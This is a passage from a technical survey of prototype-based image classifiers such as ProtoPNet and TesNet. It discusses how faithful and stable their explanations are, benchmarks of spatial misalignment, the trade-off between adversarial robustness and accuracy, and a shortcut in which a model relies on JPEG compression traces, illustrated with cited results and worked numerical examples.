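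Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters in some pictures but not others. They ask whether its explanation should include the noisy pixels, and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the model probably needs to see every influence, including the noise. But to understand both the model and the phenomenon it predicts, a person needs the stable influences, and for this purpose Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require the explanation to be even more robust than the model.

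The second kind of explanation can be useful, but it describes what the model tends to do with similar pictures. A doctor who asks why the model flagged a particular scan needs the first kind, even if a slightly different scan would have produced a different answer.

### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

A common way to stabilise an explanation is to compute it for many slightly altered copies of the input and average the results. SmoothGrad does this with the gradient. Researchers disagree about how averaging affects faithfulness.

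Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount of smoothing usually made explanations both less sensitive and more faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and test their theory on six explanation methods and four backbones. The method proposed in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which approximates the median of many explanations, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but raised it significantly on the paper's own "robust" versions of those measures.

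The model that outputs the larger of two numbers shows how such results can all be right. Suppose one explanation gives the exact gradient, and another averages it over a neighbourhood that includes both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). The table gives their infidelity at (1.00, 0.99) when the test lowers one number at a time, by a small or a large amount.

| Explanation | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Infidelity, lowering by 0.005 | Infidelity, lowering by 0.5 |
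|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.120 |
| Averaged gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.000006 | 0.060 |

For tiny changes, the exact gradient is perfect and averaging makes it worse. For large changes, averaging halves the infidelity, because the second number takes over almost as soon as the first one falls. So smoothing can make an explanation worse at describing one input and better at describing its surroundings, and someone has to decide which of these it should describe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that determine what an explanation means, and recommends that papers report it.

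*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also concludes that there is sometimes a trade-off. It adds that when a model is its own explanation, the explanation is exactly as sensitive as the model. This matters for built-in interpretability because smoothing the scores that a prototype network adds up changes the network itself.

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) built a model that multiplies each of a few learned concepts by a coefficient, and a network computes new coefficients for every input. A penalty during training keeps the coefficients almost constant around each input, so the model behaves locally like a weighted sum of the concepts. The paper still tests faithfulness separately from stability, by setting coefficients to zero one at a time and checking whether removing larger ones causes larger drops in the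 predicted probability.

Stability achieved in this way doesn't have to make the explanation less faithful, because the model changes along with it. Tan and Tian likewise prove that robust models have robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness. But this applies only to the parts of an explanation that the model computes. A prototype network doesn't compute the rectangle on the photograph, so the rectangle can be stable and still mark the wrong pixels.

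### Changing everything outside the box

Perturbation can test whether an explanation is correct if researchers first work out what the explanation implies about the model. If a prototype's score comes from the pixels inside its box, changing the pixels outside the box shouldn't affect the score. This test doesn't require the model to reason the same way about two pictures, and the perturbation can be large.

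Carmichael and colleagues calculated that a single cell's vector can usually depend on the whole photograph, which is good reason to expect prototype networks to fail. A filter three pixels wide mixes each position with its neighbours, a second one on top of it draws on an area five pixels across, and the area keeps growing through dozens of layers.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem spatial misalignment. They define it as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that any modification outside the highlighted region can cause. Nobody can try every modification, so they search for a damaging one:

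1. Find the prototype with the highest score on a test photograph.
2. Enlarge its similarity map and draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels above the 90th percentile.
3. Use projected gradient descent to lower the prototype's score by changing only pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 steps of at most 0.01 each.
4. Compute the similarity map and the rectangle again.

They then average three measures over all test photographs:

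location change = 1 − (area where the old and new rectangles overlap) / (area they cover together)

activation change = (old score − new score) / old score

rank change = new rank − old rank

The rank is the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the chosen one. Suppose a prototype's score falls from 3.04 to 2.28, its rectangle stays the same size but shifts to cover only half of its old area, and four prototypes of other species overtake it. The activation change is 25%, the location change is 67% and the rank change is 4.

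Sacha and colleagues tested four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone on CUB and trained each three times. The first two measures are in per cent.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
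| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

ProtoPool was the most affected on location, and ProtoPNet on the other two measures. ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost almost a quarter of its score on average, although nothing inside the box had changed. TesNet was the least affected on all three measures.

The activation change is the clearest evidence of misalignment, because rank and accuracy can also change without it. A species has several prototypes, and altering the picture outside the head will weaken the matches of those that correctly detect the tail or the feet. The result doesn't mean that a quarter of ProtoPNet's score normally comes from outside the box, because the search looks for the most damaging change it can find.

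Networks are hard to compare because they compute similarity differently. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm that is very steep for close matches. If the squared distance rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the score falls from 3.04 to 2.40, or 21%. TesNet projects the picture's vectors onto the prototype, and this projection has no such steep region. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason for TesNet's good results. When they removed the training terms that keep TesNet's prototypes apart, its activation change stayed low, at 1.6% to 2.2%.

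A network could also get a perfect activation score by giving every picture the same similarity, so the measures need to be read together. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from InfoDisent, a prototype method that leaves its pretrained backbone unchanged. The highlighted prototype was almost perfectly stable, with a location change of 0.37% and an activation change of 0.11%. But on average, almost 14 prototypes from other classes overtook the strongest one, and accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%.

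### Training a network to stay inside the box

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, each picture passes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region masked. A penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps, which pushes the network to compute the prototype's score from the visible region alone. The extra pass adds about 40% to training time. They combine this penalty with a method that needs less computation, which covers random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise.

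With both methods, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and its location change from 24.0% to 8.5%, at almost the same accuracy. The random rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0%, and they were enough for TesNet, whose activation change fell to 0.1%. ProtoPool's fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%, so the remedy works better for some designs than for others.

ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues' own network, does not retrain the backbone. It groups the backbone's vectors into a fixed list of prototypes and trains only the weights that connect the prototypes to the classes. With a small vision transformer, its activation change was 0.07% and its accuracy fell by 0.35 points. The location change was still 20.3%, close to ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues blame inaccurate methods of drawing the activated region. If they are right, the pictures that people see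 are unstable even though the network's scores are stable.

### Blacking out the pixels inside the patch

Sacha and colleagues' test can show that a box leaves out pixels that matter, but not whether the pixels inside it matter. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested that by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much of the similarity score remained. For ProtoTree on birds, the usual method of enlarging the similarity map was hardly better than choosing pixels at random.

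ProtoPNet had the same problem on photographs of cars. In the test pictures, the usual method left 0.88 of the score, random pixels left 0.94 and Prototype Relevance Propagation left 0.68. The usual method's apparent success with ProtoPNet on cropped birds therefore doesn't extend to other pictures.

These shares can only be interpreted by comparing them with the random baseline. On cropped birds, blacking out random pixels left 0.93 of ProtoPNet's score in test pictures but only 0.77 in the training pictures that the prototypes came from. The steep logarithm probably explains this difference too. After projection, a prototype matches its own training picture exactly, so almost any disturbance causes a large drop in the score.

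Xu-Darme and colleagues also measured how much of a prototype's training picture they had to black out to remove 80% of the score. It took less than 2% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, and about 7% for ProtoTree or for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. Most of a score can depend on a small area, even though the network's structure lets the whole picture influence the score. This is compatible with Sacha and colleagues' results, since adversarial noise can exploit many weak influences at once.

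Blacking out pixels may lower a score even when no important part is hidden, because networks don't normally process pictures of birds with black patches in them. Xu-Darme and colleagues kept the blacked-out area small for this reason.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, solved this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can remove any part and render the scene again, showing the background where the part was. Half of the training pictures also have parts removed at random, so the network is trained on birds with missing parts, such as a beak. If several species fit the remaining parts, the training labels include all of them.

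To test correctness, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how far the score of the bird's class falls. They then compare the order of these drops with the order of importance in the explanation:

correctness = 1/2 + 1/2 × average rank correlation

The score is 1 if the two orders always agree, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are always reversed. ProtoPNet scored 0.24, which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so its explanations tended to rank the less important parts higher. Every other method with a correctness score got at least 0.51, and the best got 0.79.

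This poor result may partly come from how Hesse and colleagues turned prototypes into importance scores. They gave every pixel in a prototype's box the same importance, based on the prototype's similarity score and class weight, although a box can cover several parts. They warn that comparisons between different types of explanation aren't completely fair. The test also assumes that each part has a separate effect. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing only one may change little, even though the network uses both.

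The patches also had problems that don't depend on this conversion. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches from test pictures. Only 510 shared a body part with the prototype they were supposed to resemble. At least four of the five body parts appeared in 18.5% of patches, and another 26.3% didn't touch any.

A patch that misses all five parts lies on the background or on the bird's body. In real photographs, the network might be using either one to identify the species. That is unlikely here because the software gives every species the same neutral body and chooses the background at random, so neither contains information about the species. Removing a background object also never noticeably lowered ProtoPNet's score for the class. Yet the network classified 94% of the birds correctly, so it must have recognised them by their parts. This is strong evidence that many of the patches didn't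 show what the network had used to identify the species.

ProtoPNet did much better on two other tests. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that its explanation marked as important, the prediction stayed the same in 91% of cases. When they removed those parts, the prediction changed in 92%. But the explanations also marked many parts that didn't matter. A box around the whole bird would pass both tests without showing which part was decisive.

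Hesse and colleagues left stability out of their main scores, partly because they believe an explanation's stability usually depends strongly on the model's. Their overall score averages correctness, completeness (which covers the tests of keeping and removing parts) and contrastivity (whether explanations for different classes highlight different parts). ProtoPNet scored 0.48. Janusz and colleagues report higher scores for InfoDisent (0.68) and ProtoQuant (0.73), but in Hesse and colleagues' tests BagNet reached 0.90, and Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, reached 0.81 on an ordinary ResNet-50.

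ProtoQuant's explanations thus did better than ProtoPNet's when researchers removed parts, and its scores changed less when they altered the surroundings. But its prototypes are hardly any better at representing a single body part. On CUB, Janusz and colleagues measured the prototypes' purity, which is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same annotated part. ProtoQuant's purity on test pictures was 0.47, and ProtoPNet's was 0.46.

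## Where accuracy and robustness pull apart

A stable prototype isn't necessarily a correct one, but people may still want prototypes that stay in place, so it matters whether stability lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate prototype networks tend to have more consistent and more stable prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training ProtoPNet against adversarial noise made its prototypes much harder to move but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The two results come from very different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other.

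### More accurate networks usually score higher

Huang and colleagues call the correlation between accuracy and their two scores strongly positive. They think it reconciles a conflict between accuracy and interpretability that affects most earlier methods. Their main evidence compares networks with the same backbone. These are the results on CUB for two of the five backbones, in per cent:

| Network | ResNet-34: accuracy | Consistency | Stability | VGG-19: accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
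|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 70.1 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 68.7 | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 15.1 | 53.8 | 78.0 | 31.6 | 60.4 |
| ProtoPool | 80.3 | 32.4 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 36.2 | 62.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.1 | 39.9 | 57.0 | 77.9 | 40.6 | 61.5 |
| TesNet | 82.8 | 53.3 | 65.4 | 81.4 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 84.0 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 82.5 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

With ResNet-34, the networks rank in the same order by accuracy and consistency, and in almost the same order by stability. Comparing every pair of the six networks on each of the five backbones gives 75 comparisons. The more accurate network is more consistent in 73 and more stable in 67. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because the same six designs recur on every backbone and ProtoTree always comes last on all three measures. Without ProtoTree, the counts are 48 and 42 out of 50.

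Huang and colleagues also compared species within a single network. For ProtoPNet with three backbones, they grouped the species by their share of consistent prototypes, and the groups with a larger share had higher average accuracy. Differences between designs cannot explain this result, but differences between species could. A species with a distinctive head, usually photographed from the side, is probably easier to classify, and its prototypes probably land on the same part more often.

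Their third piece of evidence is that ProtoPNet's consistency score rises during training. Accuracy normally rises too, but any two quantities that grow over time will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The test also didn't cover stability.

Their explanation is that a prototype network is supposed to compare a part of the new bird with the same part of a training bird. If it compares a head with a stomach instead, it is more likely to choose the wrong species. This is plausible, but a prototype can be useful without always matching the same body part. If only one species in the dataset is bright yellow, a prototype that responds to yellow feathers anywhere on the body would help identify that species, even if the prototype best matched the wing in one picture and the belly in the next.

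### Exceptions in the same tables

On VGG-19, TesNet is 3.4 points more accurate than ProtoPNet but 2.2 points less stable. It is also less stable than ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet, although it is at least three points more accurate than either. On ResNet-152, Deformable ProtoPNet is four points more accurate than ProtoPNet but 3.2 points less stable. Some of these differences in stability might disappear with retraining, since the tables don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

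The correlation also seems to depend on comparing different designs. ProtoPNet gets its best consistency and stability scores with VGG-19, one of its two least accurate backbones. On PartImageNet, Huang and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is most accurate (83.4%) but least consistent (10.6%) with DenseNet-161. Newer designs often improve several things at once, which could produce a correlation across designs even if accuracy and stability had little direct effect on each other.

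The clearest exception comes from combining models. Huang and colleagues added up the class scores of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. All the networks below use a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ProtoTree | 82.2 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6 | 17.2 | 19.8 |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
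| One ProtoPool | 85.5 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Five ProtoPools | 87.6 | 34.4 | 45.7 |
| Huang and colleagues' network, one copy | 87.1 | 56.9 | 67.8 |

Combining five ProtoTrees raised accuracy by five points and left the consistency and stability scores almost unchanged. This makes sense because the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their class scores are added, while each prototype still matches the same part of the picture as before. The five trees together are as accurate as one copy of Huang and colleagues' network, but their consistency is 40 points lower and their stability 49 points lower. They are also harder to read than a single tree, since a user would have to follow about 40 decisions per picture instead of about eight.

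Pretraining can have a similar effect. With a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoTree's accuracy was 71.2%, 11 points lower than with the ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Its consistency was the same, at 16.4%, and its stability was slightly higher, at 23.2%.

ProtoTree's scores aren't fully comparable with those of most other networks. Each of its prototypes isn't tied to a single species, so Huang and colleagues tested each one on the 30 pictures it matched best. This difference in testing doesn't affect the comparison between one tree and five.

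### Training ProtoPNet against adversarial noise

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst small change to each picture. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training pictures, while adversarial training minimises

average over training pictures x of (largest error on any picture within distance ε of x)

In practice, the software perturbs each picture to make the network do as badly as it can, and then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the perturbed picture. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version that perturbs each picture in a single step from a random start. They allowed the same amount of noise as in their attack. They measured accuracy on clean pictures, accuracy when noise tries to change the predicted class, and how often they could move one of a picture's five strongest prototypes (all in per cent):

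| Backbone and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Prototype attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had not assumed that adversarial training would work, because it protects the predicted class, whereas their attack moves a prototype without changing the class. It helped a lot, but the attack still succeeded on about a third of the pictures with ResNet-18 and a quarter with ResNet-34. The training also roughly doubled the ResNet-34 network's mistakes on CUB's test pictures, from about 1,180 to about 2,390.

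The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Hoffmann and colleagues attacked only pictures that each network had classified correctly. An adversarially trained network classifies fewer pictures correctly, and these are probably the easier ones, on which the prototypes may also be harder to move.

Better training might also reduce the loss of accuracy. The experiments used one method for ten epochs (passes through the training pictures) and kept most of the settings from standard training. They didn't include an ordinary ResNet trained in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the prototypes. A milder precaution, adding JPEG-compressed pictures to the training data, reduced accuracy much less.

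### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that adversarial training typically lowers accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and robustness trade off even in a fairly simple setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, explains that a classifier can be highly accurate by combining many features only weakly related to the class, but a robust classifier must ignore these features and accept lower accuracy.

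An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the class 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class.

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The shift of 0.03 is three times that, so the sign of the average gives the correct class about 99.9% of the time.

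Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This change is much smaller than the noise in each weak feature, but it moves their average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Changing the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 doesn't alter its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

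No classifier in this example can be both robust and more than 90% accurate. To exceed 90%, it has to be right in some cases where the strong feature is wrong, so it has to rely on the weak features. The attacker can then make the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that robust networks learn different features, which tend to match human perception better. If this is true of prototype networks, adversarial training might make their prototypes more sensible but their predictions less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test this or report consistency or stability scores for their adversarially trained networks.

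Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the boundary between two classes. With standard training, Hoffmann and colleagues' ResNet-34 has an ordinary error of 20.4% and a boundary error of 79.6%, which add up to 100%. Adversarial training lowers the boundary error by 45 points to 34.6% but raises the ordinary error by about 21 points to 41.2%, for a total of 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues designed their training method, TRADES, to trade one kind of error off against the other.

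Researchers still disagree about how general the trade-off is. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposed that adversarial training loses accuracy because the models are too simple, rather than because of an intrinsic flaw in the training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that one simplified kind of model loses some accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier work, describing the trade-off as well established for linear models and noting that additional unlabelled data can improve robustness in small neural networks.

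Photographs of birds give some reason to side with Nakkiran. An ornithologist can identify a bird accurately and isn't misled by invisible noise, so it should be possible in principle to be both accurate and robust on this task, unlike in the example with 10,000 weak features, where no one can be both. But a current network may not be able to learn this from about 30 training pictures per species.

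All of this theory is about the predicted class. It applies to prototypes only by analogy, because a prototype can move from the head to the stomach without bringing the picture any closer to another species.

### How both findings can be true

Huang and colleagues found their correlation across networks with different designs, while Hoffmann and colleagues changed how a single design was trained. Another prototype network can therefore be more accurate than ProtoPNet and have more stable prototypes, even if making either network resistant to attacks would reduce its accuracy.

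This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also changed a single design and improved all three measures. Their two additions to a revised ProtoPNet raised accuracy with ResNet-34 from 82.3% to 83.6% and then to 84.0%, and both scores rose as well. The same happened at each step with the other four backbones.

However, the second addition, which preserves spatial information in the deep layers, lowers accuracy if it is too strong. When Huang and colleagues increased its weight in training from 0.5 to 0.7, the consistency and stability scores rose but accuracy fell on all three backbones they tested. With DenseNet-121, for example, consistency rose from 68.1% to 70.5% and stability from 67.6% to 68.6%, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 84.8%. Fixing a flaw in a network can therefore improve accuracy and both scores together, but strengthening the fix further can create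 a trade-off between them, though in this case a very small one.

The type of noise also matters, because random noise is a much weaker test than adversarial noise. When Huang and colleagues switched from random to adversarial noise, ProtoPNet's stability with ResNet-34 fell from 53.8% to 26.2%, and their own network's fell from 72.1% to 60.8%. But the six networks stayed in the same order, so the more accurate ones were still generally more stable. The type of noise therefore explains why the scores are lower under attack, but not why accuracy and stability rise together in one paper and move in opposite directions in the other.

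A more likely reason is that adversarial training requires more of the network. Huang and colleagues' additions help prototypes find the right part in ordinary pictures, which also helps classification. Adversarial training requires the network to get the class right even after the worst change the attack can find, so the network may have to stop using details that help on ordinary pictures.

Some researchers have tried to design prototype networks that lose less accuracy. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) combines fast adversarial training with a method that pushes prototypes far apart. In its examples from CUB and a dataset of cars, an attack lowered the scores of the strongest prototypes, but these prototypes still belonged to the correct class. The examples were selected, and they don't show that each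 prototype stayed on the same part.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than other defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. But its prototypes represent whole classes, so it doesn't test whether a prototype stays on the same part of an object, such as a wing or a head.

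### Different scores at almost the same accuracy

Accuracy can also stay about the same while consistency and stability change a lot. In *OPAL*, removing the competition between channels and the best-location rule lowered accuracy on CUB by only 0.6 points, but lowered consistency and stability by more than ten points each. Without these two rules, a channel passes on its average over the whole image.

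A likely reason is that an average can combine evidence from everywhere in the image, so the classifier has little need for a channel to peak at one particular body part. The user still sees only the peak. On the car and flower datasets, accuracy alone would give no reason to keep the two rules, because the version without them was slightly more accurate than the full network (90.6% against 90.3% on cars, and 96.3% against 96.1% on flowers).

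Removing just the competition between channels had a more visible effect. *OPAL* measures how many of a class's prototypes pile up in the same place:

collapse = 1 − (number of different locations − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

With five prototypes, collapse is 0% if they all peak in different cells and 100% if they all peak in the same one. On photographs of cats and dogs, removing the competition raised average collapse from 1.0% to 93.2%, so the five prototypes usually marked a single spot. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.2%. On CUB, the same change raised collapse from 1.7% to 77.3% but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so accuracy is not a reliable sign of this fault.

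In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) ran two searches for good training settings, each with the same amount of computing time. They optimized only accuracy in the first search, and both accuracy and a prototype score in the second. The prototype score is the average of consistency, stability and a sparsity score that rewards using fewer prototypes. Across three backbones and two types of prototype, the second search raised the prototype score by 2.8 to 15.9 points and changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. They also found many models with similar accuracy but very different prototype scores, which is another example of the Rashomon effect.

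It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from more stable prototypes. For simple prototypes, sparsity is the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. Cutting the prototypes per class from ten to two would raise sparsity from 10% to 50% and add 13 points to the combined score, even if the remaining prototypes were no more consistent or stable. The result still shows that a network's prototypes can score better on this measure with little loss of accuracy.

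With post-hoc prototypes, accuracy can't change at all. The method in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* starts with an ordinary trained classifier, which has a list of weights v for each class. It splits this list into a few prototypes that add up to it exactly:

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The split doesn't change the class score, so the predictions stay the same. But there are many ways to split the same weights. Suppose v = (3, 1), and a picture has the features (2, 0) at the head and (0, 2) at the wing. The table shows how strongly each prototype responds to the two locations under two splits.

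| Split | Prototype | Response at head | Response at wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| A | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |

Split A gives the user one prototype for the head and one for the wing, while split B gives two copies of a prototype that always responds more strongly to the head. In both splits, the responses add up to 6 at the head and 2 at the wing. Accuracy can't show which split is better because the classifier is the same.

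*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* reports a real case in which consistency and stability changed while the predictions stayed identical. The method first finds parts that recur in the pictures of a class, then distributes the remainder of the class weights among them. Distributing the remainder so that each prototype's map stays close to its original shape gave much higher consistency and stability than dividing it proportionally.

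With ResNet-34 on CUB, the post-hoc prototypes reached 62.3% consistency and 79.5% stability at 82.3% accuracy. Huang and colleagues' revised ProtoPNet, before its two additions, had the same accuracy but only 52.9% consistency and 66.3% stability. With VGG-19, the post-hoc prototypes were less stable than ProtoPNet's (56.9% against 60.4%), but their classifier was 3.2 points more accurate.

Accuracy depends heavily on the remainder. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 classifier that used only the three recurring parts found for each class was 16.4% accurate, and adding the remainder brought it back to 75.1%. Even with ten parts per class, accuracy without the remainder was only 28.4%. The finished prototypes highlight roughly the same regions as the original parts, but much of the network's ability to tell classes apart comes from weights that the method added afterwards and deliberately kept from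 changing those regions.

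## Where appearance disagrees with the other two criteria

Looking only at the regions that these post-hoc prototypes highlight would not reveal how much accuracy depends on the rest. Built-in prototypes can also look sensible without showing what a network relies on. Hoffmann and colleagues set up a case in which they knew in advance what the pictures would leave out.

### Sensible prototypes that relied on compression

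JPEG compression makes an image file smaller by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100 of CUB's 200 species at random, compressed every picture of those species to 20% quality, left the other 100 unchanged, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. Something similar could happen by accident if the pictures of different classes came from different sources.

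In their examples, the prototypes looked right. A prototype showing part of a bird matched a similar-looking part of a compressed test picture with a high score. But when they gave the network the uncompressed version of the same picture, the score dropped sharply. Accuracy dropped too, as these results in per cent show:

| Backbone | Ordinary training and test | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half compressed in training, none in test | Random compression in training, none in test |
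|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

With ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 44.8%. The pictures of the 100 untouched species are identical in both tests, so accuracy on the other half must have dropped by about 71 points. If accuracy was originally the same on both halves, the network recognised only about 9% of the birds in the pictures that lacked the compression.

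An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this fault. When the test pictures had the same compression as the training pictures, the faulty network scored 80.2%, while a normally trained network scored 75.8%. The faulty network probably did better because the compression narrowed the possible species to half.

The highlighted patches could not reveal the problem because a patch shows where the network found a match, but not which property of the pixels produced it. Compression affects the whole picture, including the bird's head. If the network responds to compression traces on the head, a box around the head is in the right place, but people see only a head. Comparing the patch with the prototype doesn't help, because the prototype comes from a training picture of the same species and has the same traces.

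An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the backbone's vectors have just two numbers, one for how red the crown is and one for how strong the compression traces are. The prototype comes from a compressed picture of a red crown, so its vector is (1, 1). Using ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001 gives these scores:

| Patch in the new picture | Vector | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
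| red crown, compressed | (0.9, 1) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| red crown, uncompressed | (0.9, 0) | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| brown crown, compressed | (0.2, 1) | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The prototype's picture shows a red crown, but a compressed image of a brown crown gets a higher score than an uncompressed image of a red one. A user who sees only the first match has no reason to suspect this.

Some of the robustness tests could also miss a model's reliance on compression traces. Sacha and colleagues change the pixels outside the box, but the traces inside it may be enough to keep the score high. Huang and colleagues' stability score is unaffected by a drop in similarity if the box stays where it is. Hoffmann and colleagues found the fault by removing the compression, which someone would try only if they already suspected that compression was the cause.

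They also checked whether removing the compression lowered all similarity scores by the same proportion, which would have kept the same prototypes at the top. In the three pictures they examined, one for each backbone, the strongest prototypes generally changed. A user could therefore get different explanations for two pictures that look the same.

The remedy was to give every training picture a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species, so that the traces no longer helped to identify the bird. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with ResNet-34 and 0.1 with VGG-19, and rose by 0.6 with ResNet-18. The similarity scores became much less erratic, though some of the problem remained. This remedy works only for a fault that someone has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound images could cause similar problems.

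### Car patches in a bird classifier

In other cases, looking at the prototypes reveals a problem that accuracy does not. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that a bird classifier was still 85.7% accurate when its prototypes were patches of cars, compared with 87.2% otherwise.

This loss of 1.5 points is about half of what ProtoPNet loses with ResNet-34, so someone judging by accuracy cost might accept the classifier. Anyone who saw the prototypes would reject the explanation, because a car doesn't look like part of a bird. Davoodi and colleagues found with TesNet that a network can classify well even if its prototypes look little like the regions they match.

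A sensible match, as the compressed birds show, is much weaker evidence for an explanation than an absurd match is against it.

### Why robust training makes heatmaps clearer

Robustness and appearance often improve together. Tsipras and colleagues compared heatmaps of the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that people notice.

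*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. If the output changes almost linearly for such small perturbations, then

largest change in output ≈ ε × (sum of the absolute gradient values)

Adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. A thousand background pixels with a gradient of 0.01 add as much to this sum as ten pixels with a gradient of 1, so removing the faint speckle lowers the penalty. This produces a sparse map, in which most values are close to zero.

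Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found another connection. They define a network's robustness on a picture as the distance to the nearest picture that it would classify differently. For a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total, the heatmap is simply the list of weights z. Its robustness on picture x is

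robustness = |x · z| / (length of z)

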